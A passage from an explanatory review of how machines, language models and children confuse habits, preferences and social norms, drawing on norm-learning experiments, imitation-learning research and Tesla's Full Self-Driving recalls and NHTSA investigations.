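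A learner that overestimates how often breaches are sanctioned can miss a rule. Suppose ten couriers cross the lawn and the owner, who is usually out, reproaches only one of them. With the researchers' settings, the nine silences outweigh the reproach so heavily that the odds of a norm fall by a factor of about 20 trillion. For a learner that knew that only one breach in ten draws a sanction, the odds would instead rise by a factor of about 4. If nobody ever enforces a rule, s is zero, and reactions provide no evidence about the rule.

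Scolding that comes from personal taste is harder to handle. The formula treats it as noise, equally likely after any step, but someone who hates to see people walk on the grass scolds only those who do. If the same neighbour reproaches five couriers for crossing, the original settings multiply the odds of a norm by about 9 billion, although all five reproaches may express one person's taste. Tan and Ong's variable for the judge's own wish would help, provided that the learner tracks who is speaking. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that future versions account for the sanctioner's trustworthiness.

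If nobody breaks the norm, this part of the method has no evidence to use. This will often happen in demonstrations, because people who collect them tend to choose demonstrators who behave well. The learner must then rely on the routes that agents choose. An agent that complies with a norm picks only from the routes that respect it, so each of these becomes more probable than if every route were open. In the experiments, agents had no favourite among the permitted routes. A learner that assumed the same of real couriers would mistake a widespread dislike of wet grass for a norm.

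Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map of 35 places with seven norms. When agents ignored the norms 30 percent of the time, the learner had this record after 20 observed trips:

| Method | Share of the learner's routes that broke no norm | Share of all permitted routes that the learner would use |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and routes combined | 67 percent | 85 percent |
| Sanctions only | 5 percent | 1 percent |
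| Routes only | 0 | 0 |

The older methods did so badly because they inferred norms too readily and therefore rejected nearly every permitted route. The combined method did much better, but a third of its routes still broke a rule. The comparison may also favor it, since the researchers wrote the test norms in the notation of their own method.

### Working out rules from how people plan

A learner that knows what people are trying to achieve can infer more from their behaviour. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone around them pursues personal goals within a common set of rules. Prohibitions in their model forbid actions that have a certain effect. Obligations have a trigger and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 percent polluted, it must be cleaned within 20 steps.

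For each candidate norm, the learner works out how a person who accepted it would plan, and compares this with what the person does:

P(action | situation, norm) ∝ exp(Q(situation, action))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after the action, minus the penalty for breaking the norm. The formula is the noisily rational one with a rule added to the person's planning.

Suppose crossing the lawn is worth 2 units more to a courier than walking round it, and breaking a norm against crossing would take away 5 units. She walks round on 12 percent of trips without the norm and on 95 percent with it, so each trip round the lawn multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 8. Each crossing divides those odds by about 19. The learner can therefore still infer the norm despite an occasional crossing, whereas in the searches for absolute bans, a single crossing rules the ban out. But the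 norm still works like a penalty, as a dislike would. The learner can tell the two apart only because it already has a model of everybody's rewards and assumes that whatever else people have in common is a norm.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while gathering apples near a river that they had to keep clean. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, considered 68 candidate norms, and accepted any whose probability reached 95 percent.

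| Steps watched | Share of the five real norms that the newcomer accepted | Share of accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 percent | 47 percent |
| 150 | 57 percent | 43 percent |
| 225 | 79 percent | 34 percent |
| 300 | 83 percent | 32 percent |

The newcomer learned norms far faster than agents that learn them by trial and error, which can need millions of steps. But the longer it watched, the larger the share of its accepted norms that were false. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6 percent of the norms the newcomer accepted were real.

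Some of these errors are mild. A rule about a river more than 40 percent polluted overlaps with one about a river more than 30 percent polluted. The newcomer updated each candidate as if it were the only norm, so evidence for one such rule also counted for the others.

Other errors involve missing actions. The newcomer concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 percent polluted, though the experienced agents had no such rule. They cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

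The newcomer also missed a norm that did exist, because people who try and fail to keep a rule can look as if they have none. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but a farmer first had to catch the cleaner, who kept moving about. Payments were so often late that the newcomer's belief in the duty averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction would both provide evidence of a norm and give agents a reason to comply with it, and that their framework could represent these effects separately. Sanctions might also have corrected some of the false norms. An agent that moved beside a very dirty river and was not sanctioned would have had some evidence that this was allowed.

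In a further experiment, the agents started with no norms and learned from one another. They tried out possible rules and grew more confident in them when others appeared to comply, until they all believed in the same ones. Many of these rules served no purpose. An agent that mistakes a coincidence for a norm and obeys it gives others a reason to make the same mistake, so a false belief about a norm can become true.

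### Learning what a group punishes

According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a sanction can teach people other than its target, because everyone who sees it or hears about it later learns what the group considers normal. If you complain to a friend that a prime minister acted improperly, your friend learns what you expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister learns nothing.

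Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built a simulation on this idea in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Agents could punish one another by zapping with a beam, and every agent could see every punishment. Each agent used these events to train a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would punish a given behavior. The agent then received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

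In one of their two games, agents ate berries of three colours. Berries grew faster if one colour dominated, so everybody gained if the group agreed on a colour and each agent did its share of the planting. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they got more total reward, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped.

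Some of the groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. Early on, their agents had happened to plant blue berries and zap those who planted nothing, and the classifiers reinforced the pattern. A learner that inferred wishes from the planting would conclude that these agents liked blue berries best. The record of who zapped whom would help correct this mistake, because it would show that agents risked punishment for planting other colours.

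That record mixes disapproval with self-interest, however, because a zap also froze its target for 25 steps, which helped an agent that wanted the same berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers first learned a simple pattern, such as agents zapping a rival for a visible berry. If so, their early predictions of disapproval were actually predictions of selfish behaviour.

The classifier also counted every missed opportunity to zap as approval. If a lawn's owner says nothing because he is shy or busy, a learner that follows this rule records that he approves of the crossing.

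Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When they let the training continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. They could not establish why, but one explanation they offer is that once agents had stopped doing something, nobody punished it any more, so the classifiers stopped labelling it as wrong and the behaviour could return. A norm that everyone follows produces no new sanctions, so a learner that relies on recent sanctions may need to keep a record of old ones for a long time.

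Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed also did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with access to all sanctions. A delivery robot would have to learn from the sanctions it witnessed, since few owners publish records of whom they have reprimanded.

### Rules written out in logic

A classifier can predict punishment without containing any rule that a person could read. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead wrote norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Each norm has a weight, and an agent that can't keep all of its norms breaks those with the lowest total weight, for as short a time as possible. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, report that this earlier work also inferred the weights, and a small set of norms, from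 the behaviour of a norm-following teacher. The methods had formal guarantees but were practical only for small tasks.

Scheutz and Little argue that an agent should represent norms explicitly rather than encode them in a reward function. An agent with explicit norms can name the rule it followed when asked to justify an action, and it can recognise when two rules conflict. A reward function only ranks actions, so an agent that has learned a penalty for going on the grass cannot explain that the owner forbade it. This is a good argument for storing rules and wishes separately, but it does not help a learner decide which is which.

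Their own method shows the gap. It assumes that every demonstrator follows the same norms, and sorts actions as follows:

1. If demonstrators always take the same action in some situation, that action is obligatory there.
2. If they take different actions, all of those are permitted.
3. Any action that no demonstrator takes is forbidden, unless the learner receives an instruction or evidence to the contrary.

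Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, and a "forbidden" action a worse one. In their simulated supermarket, the learner watched 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets and marked an action as obligatory in 278 of the 349 squares that required a decision. The demonstrator had learned its route from a reward that included a small penalty for every step, so most of these actions were probably marked obligatory only because they led quickly to the baskets.

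The restrictions were still useful. The learner reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms, while an ordinary learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. A robot that copies a careful demonstrator this closely is safe as long as nothing unexpected happens, but if it ends up in a square that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action.

A second procedure looks for changes common to all trips. From two complete shopping trips, it derived the rule that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put food in it, pay and go to the exit. The simulation had a norm against leaving with unpaid food, but none that required a basket. The procedure gave paying and having a basket the same logical form because both trips included them. Observing sanctions could have distinguished the two, since no one would complain about a shopper who carried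 milk to the till by hand.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predict familiar norms better than individual people do. But two tests from 2026 show that models are only partly able to work out an unfamiliar norm from a group's behaviour.

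In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer agent discusses exam questions with two other agents, which reply "No response" if its message breaks their norm. Most of the 48 norms are arbitrary, such as ending every message with the invented word "klomble". The newcomer answers more questions correctly if it gains access to the discussion, so it has a reason to learn the norm. With only a memory of past discussions, it rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model. It did better with an added component that studied the discussions and edited its messages to fit the norm.

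Once the members also had unenforced quirks, the newcomers that were better at following the norm also copied more of the quirks. Many of the models copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. One newcomer should have learned only to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but it inferred that every message needed the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish".

The discussions contained the evidence needed to avoid this mistake, since each quirk belonged to an individual member and others kept their access without it. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or that modelled what other members expected, copied fewer quirks but still copied some.

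In another version, the newcomer had a 200-word limit and some quirks were long, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that could tell the norm from the quirks would have left out the sonnet, but accuracy and compliance with the norm usually both fell steeply. They fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model tested.

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, used more natural norms. They placed each of six language models in simulated group chats 1,000 times, without telling it anything about the norm. In one chat, for example, friends respond to bad exam results with dark jokes and may mock or ignore anyone who offers earnest sympathy.

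Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone within three turns of a sanction 84 percent of the time. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest rate of the six models, at 58 percent. Across all six, the rate was 80 percent after a direct complaint and 61 percent after mockery. These responses show that a model detected the disapproval, but a model can apologise without identifying which rule it broke.

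Jacniacki and Bilski checked whether models learned norms from demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm less often after their first breach if they had seen more demonstrations of it beforehand, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The other four models showed no clear relationship. The negative correlations may overstate the learning, because a model would break a norm that suits its usual style later and less often even without learning from the demonstrations.

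The researchers paired each of several norms with its opposite to find out how much of the compliance came from such default habits. Models complied 99 percent of the time in groups that used informal address, but only 64 percent of the time in groups that expected formal address. If the researchers had tested only informal groups, they would have credited the models with learning a norm when the models were mostly writing as they do by default.

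## When do learners turn habits into rules?

Learners turn habits into rules when they see a narrow range of behaviour and assume from the start that what people do is what they ought to do. Young children assume this so strongly that they can infer a rule from a single act. Some machines are designed with the same assumption. Others copy a person's routine without learning any rule, but their behaviour can look the same until circumstances change. Learning a pointless rule can help a group, but only if its members enforce it.

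### Children who protest

In experiments published in 2016, psychologists had three-year-olds watch an adult do something spontaneously, without any sign from the adult that this was the right way to do it. When somebody else then acted differently, children protested as if that person had broken a rule that applied to everyone. They had inferred a norm from a single act, which isn't enough to show a habit.

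Children also turn their own routines into rules for other people. In another pair of studies, children came up with a way to play a game and then watched a newcomer play it differently. Five-year-olds protested, and so did three-year-olds, though less often. Their protests did not clearly depend on whether they had invented the game together or alone, or on whether the instructions had mentioned rules.

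Children often copy useless steps too, which psychologists call over-imitation. For example, if an adult taps a box before opening it, the child will often tap it as well. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015), citing experiments by Kenward (2012) and their own from 2013, report that children also expect other people to perform the whole sequence and protest if someone leaves out the useless step. Children may see the steps as parts of a single conventional activity, or they may tap the box to please an adult who likes to see it done, which would make the tapping a response to a preference. The protests seem to fit the first explanation better, because a child who only wanted to please the adult would have little reason to correct a third person.

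Older children draw similar conclusions about groups. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes a study by Steven Roberts and colleagues, who told participants about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. The participants then judged individuals who did or did not behave like their own group, such as a Hibble who played with toys Glerks usually used. Children aged 4 to 13 thought individuals should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad if they didn't. The tendency declined with age, and adults did not make the same judgements.

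Adults also turn habits into rules. Tworek and Cimpian, who ran five studies with 629 children and adults, argue that people infer what ought to be done from what is done partly because of how they explain regularities. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may think of the beauty of roses and overlook the history of the custom. If people give roses because they are beautiful, giving them seems good. This bias is especially misleading for habits, because their causes often lie in the past. Someone who sees couriers walking round a lawn may decide that people should walk on the paths, without knowing that the old building site is the real reason for the couriers' route.

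Mistaking an adult's preference for a norm can also change what children do. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) report that young children conform more to norms than to preferences, so a child who makes this mistake is more likely to go along with the preference.

The protests may not show that children believe in a rule. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests a simpler explanation for much early enforcement. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and usually find unexpected events unpleasant. A child who sees unfamiliar behaviour may feel bad and become unfriendly without thinking that anyone has broken a rule. Familiarity seems unlikely to develop after one viewing, but surprise could still explain some of the protests.

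What the children say could help decide between these explanations. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a response to Heyes, contrasts "I do not like your behavior", which reports a feeling, with "Your behavior is inappropriate", which makes a claim about what is permissible. An experiment that counts every objection as evidence of a norm would miss this difference, as would a robot that did the same with every complaint about the lawn.

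### When a narrow rule is a reasonable guess

Some inferences from a few examples are sound. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argue that people learn many rules by a kind of statistical reasoning, in which similar examples support a narrow rule because random examples of a broad rule would probably be more varied.

Suppose the grounds have five planted areas, and a new courier hears about three people who got into trouble, all of them for walking on the front lawn. The rule might cover only the front lawn, or it might cover all five areas. Both rules are consistent with the examples. But if people break the broad rule equally often in all five areas, and the examples are a random selection of breaches, the chance that all three come from the front lawn is

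(1/5)³ = 1/125

The narrow rule makes this certain, so the examples favour it by 125 to 1. In general, if a broad rule covers k times as many equally likely cases as a narrow one, n examples that all fit the narrow rule favour it by kⁿ to 1.

This reasoning depends on how the examples reached the learner. If the courier heard all three stories from a gardener who looks after only the front lawn, the stories would have been about the front lawn under either rule, and the factor drops from 125 to 1. One experiment tested whether people take this into account. Adults and children saw members of unfamiliar groups break a new rule, and judged whether the rule applied only to the group that the examples came from. The 480 adults responded appropriately to the statistical evidence. Among the 120 children, those aged seven and eight also used it, but those aged five and six did not. This makes it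 harder to explain the three-year-olds' protests as the result of careful statistical reasoning.

The reasoning can also fail when the examples show what people do rather than what they get into trouble for. Suppose a colleague has four equally likely routes and takes the path ten times. If she chose independently each time, her trips favour "you must take the path" over "take any route" by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If she has a settled habit, her trips again reflect only one choice, and the factor is 4.

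A three-year-old could also get a factor of about 4 from one act, if an adult with no rule in mind would have been equally likely to do any of four things. This would raise the child's estimate that the act follows a rule from 10 percent to 31 percent, or from 50 percent to 80 percent. On this account, the children who protested after one act must have started with a high expectation that such acts follow rules. That expectation may be sensible for a small child whose parents spend much of the day showing how things are done, but it would be less sensible for a robot watching couriers who are only trying to finish their shift.

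### Machines that copy the last move

Some machines are built on the same assumption that the children make. Scheutz and Little's learner, for example, treats an action as obligatory if every demonstrator takes it. Constraint inference makes a similar mistake when it bans places that the demonstrators had no reason to visit, or when it learns constraints from one task that would block other tasks.

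Many imitators contain no rules. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, a learner trains on recordings to predict what the demonstrator will do from what the demonstrator sees. Anything that helps the prediction can influence the learner's behaviour, including signs of what the demonstrator did a moment earlier.

The standard example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a camera records the road and the dashboard ten times a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds in every thirty. An imitator that just repeats the previous action is wrong in only two of every 300 frames, the one where the braking starts and the one where it stops, so it predicts the driver correctly 99.3 percent of the time. On the road, it would never start to brake. If it took over a car already stopped at a red light with the brake on, it would stay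 there after the light turned green.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) showed that this happens in practice. In several standard control tasks, the researchers gave some imitators information about the demonstrator's previous action, which in Atari games was a number in the corner of the screen. Across the tasks, these imitators performed worse than those without it. In a driving task, imitators that could see where the car had been predicted new recordings of the demonstrator better than those that could not, but drove much worse.

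Testing an imitator on more recordings can therefore hide the fault, because in recordings the previous action always comes from someone who had a reason for it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both trace the problem to a common cause behind the cue and the action. For example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake and the light come on. The light then predicts more braking only because the hazard is still there.

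Collecting more data of the same kind may not help and, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), can even make an imitator worse. In the remedy the survey describes, the learner first trains policies that rely on different possible causes, such as the road alone or the road and the light. It then uses targeted interventions to find out which set of causes is right. The survey also reports a similar confusion when learners infer rewards from people's comparisons of behaviour. This occurred in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons, so asking people to choose between recordings does not automatically solve the problem.

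If anything, the faulty imitator has turned the driver's reasoned response into something like a habit, which is the opposite of turning a habit into a rule. A cue triggers the response whether or not the driver's reason for it is present. Nothing the imitator learned concerns what other drivers should do, and telling it that it may drive on would not change its behavior.

Animals can also develop a shared pattern by copying, without any rule. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that watched other females mate and then preferred males of the same colour. Such preferences spread through a population and became local traditions. By Hart's test, this would be at most a custom, because no fly criticises another for choosing a different colour.

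The right repair depends on the cause of the fault. A robot that walks round the lawn because its last step was on the path needs experience in which the right next step differs from the previous one. A robot that has inferred a ban needs evidence about the owner, such as permission to cross. An engineer could not tell from a recording of either robot which repair it needs.

Language models can also copy too much. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomers picked up members' quirks. They could not have told the quirks from the norms by looking for pointless behavior, because the researchers deliberately made the norms just as pointless, partly by adapting formatting instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

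### Why pointless rules exist

Real groups have many pointless rules, so a learner can't avoid false rules by ignoring everything that seems to serve no purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. In one season, they carried 402 arrows on nine trips but used only nine arrows, since they shot most of their game with shotguns.

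A machine that learned arrow-making from these men might work out which steps make an arrow fly well and drop the rest, which would break the group's norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' best evidence that the extra steps are rules is that the Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are far longer than usual and have brightly coloured feathers. Without the mockery, an observer might have taken the other men's dark feathers for a habit.

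Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "silly rule" for a rule, such as a dress code, that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. They stress that such rules often matter a great deal to the people who follow them. They argue that groups have silly rules because newcomers can learn from them how a group treats its other rules. By watching whether people enforce a dress code, a newcomer can judge whether they are likely to enforce the rule against theft, which is less harmful than finding out by being robbed.

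The test used simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of a breach and another is a bystander. If the bystander is a punisher, meaning an agent that punishes breaches, nobody breaks the rule. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 unit if nobody breaks it and loses 1 if somebody does. When the rule is silly, the potential victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount to signal that they will punish, and any agent can leave the group for good. Ignoring the signalling loss, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the agents are punishers.

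In the first test, 60 percent of the agents were punishers, and all agents were fairly sure of this, as if they had already observed 50 bystanders. They had little left to learn, so silly rules did harm, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often as the cost of signalling rose. At that share of punishers, a victim gains 0.2 units on average from an interaction under an important rule. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, each important interaction comes with nine silly ones, and a signalling cost of 0.02 units for each of the ten adds up to 0.2 units, which cancels the gain.

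The researchers then made the agents as unsure about the share of punishers as if they had observed only two bystanders, while the true share stayed at 60 percent. A single bystander who failed to punish would now lower an agent's estimate from 60 to 40 percent, which might be enough to make it leave. If signalling required little sacrifice, silly rules helped, because agents could gather evidence from many low-stakes interactions. When nine in ten interactions were silly, about 75 percent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of about 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

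When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. In the model this is also an advantage, because agents do better to leave a group with so few punishers.

### Practice at enforcing rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit. They simulated agents that earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One colour of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, the poison cut the value of further berries to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten so many other berries that it could not work out which had caused the harm.

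The researchers compared groups with no rules, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless one. An agent that ate a taboo berry appeared in a different colour to the others, who could earn points by zapping it. Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with one taboo learned to avoid it, and agents with two learned faster. Groups with both taboos also earned more in total during the middle of training, though not at the end.

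Köster and colleagues attribute the result to the extra practice the harmless berry gave agents at recognising and punishing violations. Once punishment was reliable, agents had a quick and clear reason to avoid both berries. In groups with only the taboo on poison, more punishment early in training went with less poisoning later (correlation −0.79). In groups with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. Tests of single agents in an empty room gave a similar pattern.

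An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the difficulty of the task. The second taboo tended to help more when there were more kinds of berries, the poison took longer to act, or more agents played together, though none of these trends was steady.

In both simulations, the silly rules were real rules. Every agent in the first simulation knew the rules from the start, and in the second, the environment marked each violator, so no agent ever had to decide whether a common behaviour was a rule. The results therefore don't show that a learner may as well treat habits as rules. The payoffs in the berry simulation show how different enforcing a nonexistent rule is from enforcing a real one.

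| What the punished agent had done | Punisher's points | Punished agent's points | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten the poisonous berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Eaten the harmless taboo berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Broken no taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The last row includes a child who protests when someone plays a game differently, and a robot that scolds people for leaving the courier's usual route. An observer also can't learn from the usual route whether the group enforces its rules, because no one cares if a courier takes another route.

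Another reason to copy apparently pointless behaviour is that its purpose may be hidden. Some groups in Latin America add ash to the pot when they cook maize. They generally can't explain the practice except as a tradition, but it helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. A newcomer who left out the ash to save time might not discover the mistake for years. This argument justifies copying a practice when leaving it out could cause serious, delayed harm, but it doesn't show that the practice is compulsory. It hardly applies to the courier's detour, since anyone can see within a minute what happens when a person walks across a lawn.

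The case for learning pointless rules is therefore strongest for a machine that joins a group whose members easily enforce them and rely on them to judge one another. Even then, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating all enforced rules alike. Pointless rules can differ from place to place for no reason, while important ones usually change only when something else does. A delivery robot that moves to another town should assume that speed limits near schools matter there too, but be less sure that a local rule about greeting the receptionist still applies. If following every rule becomes too burdensome, it should drop the greeting first.

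They leave open whether machines should help enforce silly rules. If many robots ignored these rules, people might have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about them. If robots enforced them, an arbitrary custom might become something more serious, and people's own reactions to a breach would reveal less about how committed they were to the rules.

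## When do learners treat rules as mere preferences?

Learners treat a rule as a preference when people break it in the demonstrations and nothing marks the violations as wrong. A learner that copies how often people do things then learns to follow the rule only as often as they did, and a learner that fits a single reward function learns how much reward outweighs breaking the rule. Both may behave acceptably in ordinary situations but break the rule when there is more to gain.

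### What a learner makes of a breach

Driving rules are written down, but people often break them. Great Britain's Department for Transport measures speeds where drivers can choose their own, away from junctions, sharp bends and cameras. In 2023, about 45 percent of cars exceeded the limit on motorways and about 44 percent on 30 mph roads, but only about 10 percent did on single-carriageway roads where the national limit for cars is 60 mph.

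Speed limits of 30 and 60 have the same legal force. Drivers probably keep to 60 on country roads mainly because few of them want to go faster there. A learner that judged limits by how often drivers obey them would still conclude that 60 is a firm limit and 30 a loose one.

Compliance with stop signs can be lower still. John Trinkaus counted drivers at a suburban American stop sign on and off from 1979 to 1996, and found that the share who stopped completely fell from 37 percent to 1 percent. These were informal counts at one place, so they can't represent drivers in general. But a machine trained on that street in 1996 would have had almost no examples of anyone obeying the sign.

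An imitator's behavior depends on how it copies recordings of drivers. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers stop fully at one junction and 20 of 100 at another, while the rest roll through at 5 miles per hour.

| How the learner copies | Where 60 of 100 drivers stop | Where 20 of 100 drivers stop |
|---|---|---|
| It picks actions at random, in the recorded proportions | Stops 60 percent of the time | Stops 20 percent of the time |
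| It always takes the most common action | Always stops | Never stops |
| It drives at the average recorded speed | Rolls through at 2 miles per hour | Rolls through at 4 miles per hour |

The learner in the last row never stops at either junction, and it drives at a speed that no driver chose.

A learner that fits a reward function to the same recordings treats the rule as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. In the noisily rational model with β at 1, stopping 60 percent of the time means that stopping is worth ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 units, more than rolling. If the seconds saved by rolling are worth 1 unit, the penalty for rolling must be 1.41 units. If the passenger is late and the same seconds are worth 3 units, rolling is worth 1.59 units more than stopping, and the model predicts a full stop only 17 percent of the time. A car that always maximized this reward would stop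 every time on ordinary days and never when the passenger was late.

A learner that fits one reward to all drivers may infer a trade-off between stopping and saving time that no driver makes. If 60 of 100 drivers accept the rule and always stop, while the other 40 ignore it, 60 percent will still stop when everyone is late. The learner would wrongly predict fewer stops, because it has averaged the two groups into one driver who obeys the rule when stopping takes little time. Searching for absolute bans doesn't help, because a single rolling stop in the recordings rules out a ban.

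If an engineer deleted the 40 rolling stops before training, all three imitators in the table would stop every time. But she must already know the rule to do this, so the rule comes from her rather than from the drivers. Deleting only the recordings that end in a crash would leave nearly all the rolling stops in the data, since most do no harm.

### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving or FSD, has rolled through stop signs. Tesla now trains FSD on human driving, but the best-documented rolling stops had a different cause, which Tesla described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

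An update in October 2020 had introduced a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions held:

1. The settings allowed the function.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
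5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused.

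Engineers had programmed this behaviour, so it was not a case of a learner mistaking a rule for a preference. The engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the filing gives no reason for the design. The function was written as a rule with an exception, though nobody with authority over the road had granted the exception. Because the conditions were explicit, the regulator could read them and Tesla could remove the whole function at once.

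Removing it did not end the breaches. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to the regulator, the cars might not stop completely at stop signs, might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, and did not always follow speed limits.

### From written code to recorded driving

According to Tesla's release notes, version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. The breaches in the 2023 recall happened before this change, so it can't have caused them.

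The new design creates the risk described above. Such a network contains no list of conditions for a regulator to read. If it rolls through stop signs, engineers have to change the clips, change how they score its driving, or add a separate check. Tesla has published little about how it selects the clips, so outsiders can't tell how many breaches they contain.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations covering about 2.9 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. FSD requires an attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying the law, so the investigation focuses on whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

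Some details of the red-light cases fit poorly with the idea that the software had copied human lawbreaking. At least some of the cars apparently stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. People seldom do that, so a learner that matched human frequencies would seldom do it either. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. That would fit a fault in how the software read those lights, and some complaints allege that cars failed to detect or display the right signal. Or the network may have learned to go when cars in the next lane go, which would be a confusion of causes like the one with the dashboard brake light.

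NHTSA has asked Tesla for the cause in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent that December. The agency counts 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and 4 media reports. It asks what the software perceived before each crash, whether this conflicted with its map data, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asks about the system's general design, but not specifically about the human driving in its training data, which one would need to test whether the software was imitating human drivers.

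Tesla took longer than planned to answer NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation and in January still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Many would turn out to be unrelated, so this figure is not a count of violations. In February, a second NHTSA memo of the same title (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over vehicle data and video. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, described the investigation as still running that month. Around then, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of the software, which concerned poor visibility. The regulator does not appear to have closed or upgraded the traffic violation investigation since, or to have published a finding about what caused the violations.

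| Claim | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Engineers programmed the rolling stops that led to the 2022 recall | Established by Tesla's own filing |
| Cars with FSD engaged entered junctions on red and crashed | Six crash reports filed under the regulator's reporting order |
| The software misread some of the lights | Alleged in complaints, and consistent with repeated incidents at one junction |
| The software learned to break rules from human drivers | Inferred from how Tesla trains it, with no published finding for or against |

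The 58 incidents also can't show whether the software breaks traffic laws more often than people do, because that depends on how far the cars drove with it engaged. The regulator has asked Tesla for those distances.

Learned lawbreaking would be more plausible for offences that human drivers commit every day, such as speeding. In October 2026, NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the limit in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, expects NHTSA to decide whether to investigate by about 21 January 2027. If the allegation is true, the taxis may have learned from people who speed past schools, or they may have failed to detect that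 the lower limit was in force. Comparing their speeds in clearly marked and poorly marked zones would help to distinguish these explanations.

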